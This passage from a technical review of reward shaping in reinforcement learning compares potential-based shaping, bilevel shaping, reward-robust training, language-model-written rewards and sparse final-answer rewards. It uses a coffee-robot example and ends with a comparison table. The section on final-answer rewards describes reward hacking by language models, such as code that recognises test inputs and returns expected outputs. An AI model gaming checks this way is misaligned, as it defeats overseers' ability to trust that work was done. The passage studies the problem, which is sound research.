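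That form is easy to get wrong. Suppose a designer rewards the change in Φ, which is minus the distance to the machine, and cuts the weight on this reward from 1 to 0 after the first move. Ignoring discounting, a robot at distance 2 can step nearer, earn 1, and then step back for free. The safe version multiplies each potential by the weight w that applies when the robot is in that state:

γw₍ₖ₊₁₎Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

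In the example, the first move now earns 0 × (−1) − 1 × (−2) = 2 wherever it leads, and the second earns nothing, so the round trip brings no advantage.

Stored experience causes a similar problem. If an algorithm replays an old step with its original potential for the first state and a newer potential for the second, the terms no longer cancel. Using the current potential for both states makes them cancel again, but the agent's learning target then shifts whenever the potential changes.

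Preserving the best policy can also remove the benefit of an exploration bonus. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, earlier methods that converted exploration bonuses into potential-based form did no better than exploring without a bonus. A newer correction, ADOPS, preserved the bonus's benefit. It uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus so that actions that are worse for the task never look better.

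Other methods test whether the added reward helps by training on two levels. The lower level trains the policy on the shaped reward, and the upper level adjusts the shaping to raise the true task return. Hu and others (2020) used this approach to adjust a weight on the designer's shaping reward. According to Bahrpeyma, their method could exploit useful shaping, ignore harmful shaping and sometimes turn an unhelpful signal into a useful one.

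For the coffee robot at a discount factor of 0.5, the upper level could count arrivals at the machine and reduce the distance penalty until the robot stopped waiting at the wall. This can repair a specification failure if arrivals are the right thing to count. But if no weight the upper level tries produces an arrival, the count stays at zero, and the upper level has a sparse-reward problem too. The method also needs extra computation, and differences between training runs may reflect chance more than the shaping.

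Bahrpeyma's tally of methods that revise an added reward has 21 entries, and none both chooses its shaping by measured return and guarantees exactly the same best policies. In theory, a method could do both, for example by learning the potential instead of the reward, since any potential used in the right form leaves the best policies unchanged. Müller and Kudenko (2026) report doing part of this with a potential learned from a vision-language model's preferences, but Bahrpeyma has not verified their guarantee.

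A learned reward can also correct the measure of distance. Zhang considers agents in which a high-level policy sets subgoals and a low-level policy tries to reach them. The low-level policy usually earns more reward the closer it gets to the subgoal in a straight line, which misleads it when an obstacle is in the way. Zhang's method builds a graph of the states the agent has visited, linking two states if the agent moved from one to the other. A network then learns to predict how strongly any two states are linked, and the low-level policy earns extra reward for reaching states that are well connected to the subgoal.

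This improved two existing methods in mazes and other tasks with a simulated ant-like robot, but took about twice as long to run. On the coffee grid, such a graph would have no link through the wall, and it would include the way round only after the robot had travelled it. The method therefore helps more by making better use of past exploration than by replacing exploration.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

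An engineer who doubts the reward can also train against a range of rewards instead of one. In *reward-robust* reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies a set of plausible rewards around the original. Training then looks for the policy whose worst return over that set is as high as possible:

max over policies π of [min over plausible rewards r of J(π, r)]

where J is the expected return. In effect, an adversary keeps searching the set for the reward that hurts the current policy most.

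Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that this search wastes effort because many rewards in the set differ only by potential-based shaping, and so rank all policies in the same order. Suppose an agent has two actions that both lead to the same next state, with rewards r₁ and r₂ that may each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the difference r₁ − r₂ affects the choice, so the adversary searches a square of reward pairs when it only needs to search a line of differences. Because its estimates are noisy, it can drift across the square without finding a reward that is worse for the policy.

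Their method keeps one representative of each group of equivalent rewards. They prove that this leaves the worst-case return of every policy unchanged, under the convention that the potential is zero at a common starting state. Projecting every reward the adversary tries would take a lot of computation, so the practical version projects only the original reward and adds a standard penalty on the policy. In their experiments, this version earned higher returns than other robust methods, and its returns fell less when they altered the rewards.

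This approach addresses specification failure and leaves search to the underlying algorithm. Whether it helps depends on which mistakes the engineer anticipates. For the coffee robot with the distance penalty and a discount factor of 0.5, waiting is worth −4 and the detour about −6.1. If the true reward might penalize each step of waiting by up to 2 more, the worst case for waiting is −8, and robust training chooses the detour. If the designer instead forgot an arrival bonus that could be anything from 0 to 100, a bonus above 66 would make the detour best. But the worst case is no bonus, so robust training leaves the robot waiting at the wall.

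### Rewards written and revised by trial

Many engineers write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does and revise the reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a reward for stacking one brick on another, which combined five complicated terms that needed careful weighting. They note that designing such a reward may sometimes be little easier than programming the behaviour directly.

Language models can now write reward programs. Eureka (2023) trains policies on the programs a model writes, then gives the model the results so that it can write better ones. Text2Reward generates programs from a description of the environment and refines them with feedback. Bahrpeyma classes both as methods that replace the task reward and check measured task performance, but don't prove that the best policy stays the same.

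This process can help with either fault. A program that leads the agent past a dead end will produce better policies than one that does not, and a program that rewards the wrong behaviour should score badly on the task measure. However, the process requires many training runs and a task measure that is itself hard to exploit.

Trial and error also fits the reward to the learner used in the trials. For example, the coffee robot's reward for progress, with an arrival bonus of 5, passes every test at a discount factor of 0.9. If someone later raises the discount factor to 0.99 so that the robot gives more weight to future rewards, pacing beside the machine becomes the best policy, and the robot stops delivering coffee. Neither a person nor a language model would see this problem in trials at 0.9. Testing each candidate reward with several discount factors and learning algorithms would reveal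 it, but would require more training.

Kwon and others (2025) use a program that revises the reward within limits that a person sets. The designer writes the task as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "visit A, then B, and never C". After each block of episodes, the program revises the reward if the agent's success rate is below a threshold. Bahrpeyma reports a proof that the best policy under the reward eventually makes as much progress on the formula as the environment allows. The guarantee covers only what is in the formula, so it doesn't stop the agent from visiting C if the designer forgets to write "never C".

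### Checking only the final answer

When training language models, a program can often check the result directly. Yang and colleagues describe the usual setup, in which the model receives a single reward after it finishes writing, based on whether its answer matches a known solution or its code passes a set of tests. They cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as evidence that such rewards can substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

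A reward based only on the final answer arrives late and carries little information. Training usually applies no discount, so every word in an answer has the same return. A correct answer therefore reinforces every step that led to it, including mistakes the model later corrected. Hard problems may give no signal. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, only about 1.6% of batches of 16 attempts contain a success. A reward for each correct step would give the model something to learn from in almost every batch.

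Step rewards also give the model more opportunities to exploit the reward. The main argument that sparse rewards are harder to hack is that a single reward at the end doesn't increase when the model stalls, as the iPhone agent did, or takes steps that merely look sensible.

But the argument holds only if the final check is sound. Under a sparse reward, a model can earn full marks with code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem, or with faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Sparse rewards avoid the errors that step scores would add, but they don't fix errors in the final check. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on each kind of reward until they performed equally well on the real task, and then compare how often they hacked the reward.

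Like Zhang's method based on Shapley values, *Dense Reward for Free* (Chan and others, 2024) spreads the final score over the answer, dividing it among individual words or word parts. Bahrpeyma notes that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping, so it does not change which answer is best.

### Where a dense reward works well

Dense rewards can speed up learning without any lasting harm. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to line up crystals for X-ray experiments. The agent sees the pattern of spots that the crystal scatters onto a detector, and it turns the crystal until a particular axis points along the beam. If dₜ is the angle left to the nearest target after step t, the reward for that step is

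100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/(d₀√t)

with another 100 for getting within five degrees of the target in at most 50 steps.

The sparse reward used for comparison was −1 per step and 100 for arriving. Over five training runs on cubic crystals, the agent learned more slowly with it than with the dense reward but performed just as well by the end.

The formula also avoids the loop that trapped the coffee robot beside the machine. Because of the √t, each degree is worth less as time passes, so the agent loses more reward by turning away from the target than it gains by turning back later. It cannot collect more than 100 in progress rewards on any route, and it gets the arrival bonus only by finishing.

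The task suits a distance reward because nothing blocks the crystal from turning towards the target. The angle is therefore a good measure of how far it has to go, and every turn changes it. By contrast, most movements of the robot arm that learned to leave its box alone did not affect the box's distance from the target, and when the untrained arm did touch the box, it usually moved it farther away. Before training, an engineer can check whether the measure of progress leads around obstacles and whether clumsy early actions improve it about as often as they worsen it.

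### Comparisons on the same task

Trott and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison, testing a distance reward, paired attempts, hindsight replay and two exploration bonuses in the same maze. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared hindsight replay with distance rewards and a count-based bonus on their robot tasks. Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with a count-based bonus on their robot arm, and Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a distance reward in mazes.

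None of these studies tests Go-Explore or novelty search against hindsight replay or paired attempts. The two robot-arm studies both involve picking up objects, but their tasks are too different to provide that comparison. The arm in the hindsight study began half of its lifting episodes with the box in its gripper, while Go-Explore's arm had to discover the grasp and sometimes open a latched door. The U-shaped maze would be a good test for all four methods, since the trap is severe and the best policy under the distance reward is still the right one.

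It is harder to compare methods that address different kinds of failure. Testing worst-case training against Go-Explore on a search problem would mostly show that worst-case training was not designed for search. A more useful experiment would combine the two methods on a task with both kinds of failure and check whether the improved search finds the intended behaviour or a new exploit.

| Design | Help with search failure | Help with specification failure | Knowledge required | Strongest test |
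|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight replay | Yes, if goals reached early help with later ones | Avoids errors from shaping, keeps errors in the success test | Which goal each state achieves | Three robot tasks learned with sparse rewards, none with shaped ones (Andrychowicz and colleagues) |
| Paired attempts | Yes, for traps that distance creates | Avoids errors from shaping, keeps errors in the success test | A distance measure, and control over starts and goals | Maze solved in 5 of 5 runs, against none with distance alone (Trott and colleagues) |
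| Adaptive or learned shaping | Often | Only when a sound task measure guides the changes | A task measure, or experience to learn from | Two hierarchical methods improved on simulated-robot tasks (Zhang) |
| Worst-case training | None by design | For errors the engineer anticipates | A set of plausible rewards | Higher returns than other robust methods, and smaller losses under altered rewards (Liu and colleagues) |
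| Rewards revised by trial | Yes, if a trial finds a reward that guides better | Some, but the reward can fit one learner too closely | A sound task measure and many training runs | Eureka's own loop, which trains policies on the candidate rewards |
| Checked final outcomes | None; success must first occur by chance | Avoids errors in step scores, keeps errors in the check | A reliable checker | Better mathematical reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 (Yang and colleagues) |
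| Potential-based shaping | Depends on the potential | None; it keeps the original ranking | A useful potential | A proof that the ranking of policies stays the same |
| Novelty search | Yes | Only if a separate test chooses the final policy | A behaviour description | Hard maze solved in 39 of 40 runs, against 3 of 40 with distance |
| Exploration bonuses | On some tasks | None, and a lasting bonus can add a fault | Little, beyond the weight of the bonus | Montezuma's Revenge, 8,152 points with RND against 2,497 without a bonus |
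| Go-Explore | Yes | None | Suitable cells, and usually a simulator that restores states | Robot arm, 198 of 200 runs reliable, while the count-based bonus found no reward |
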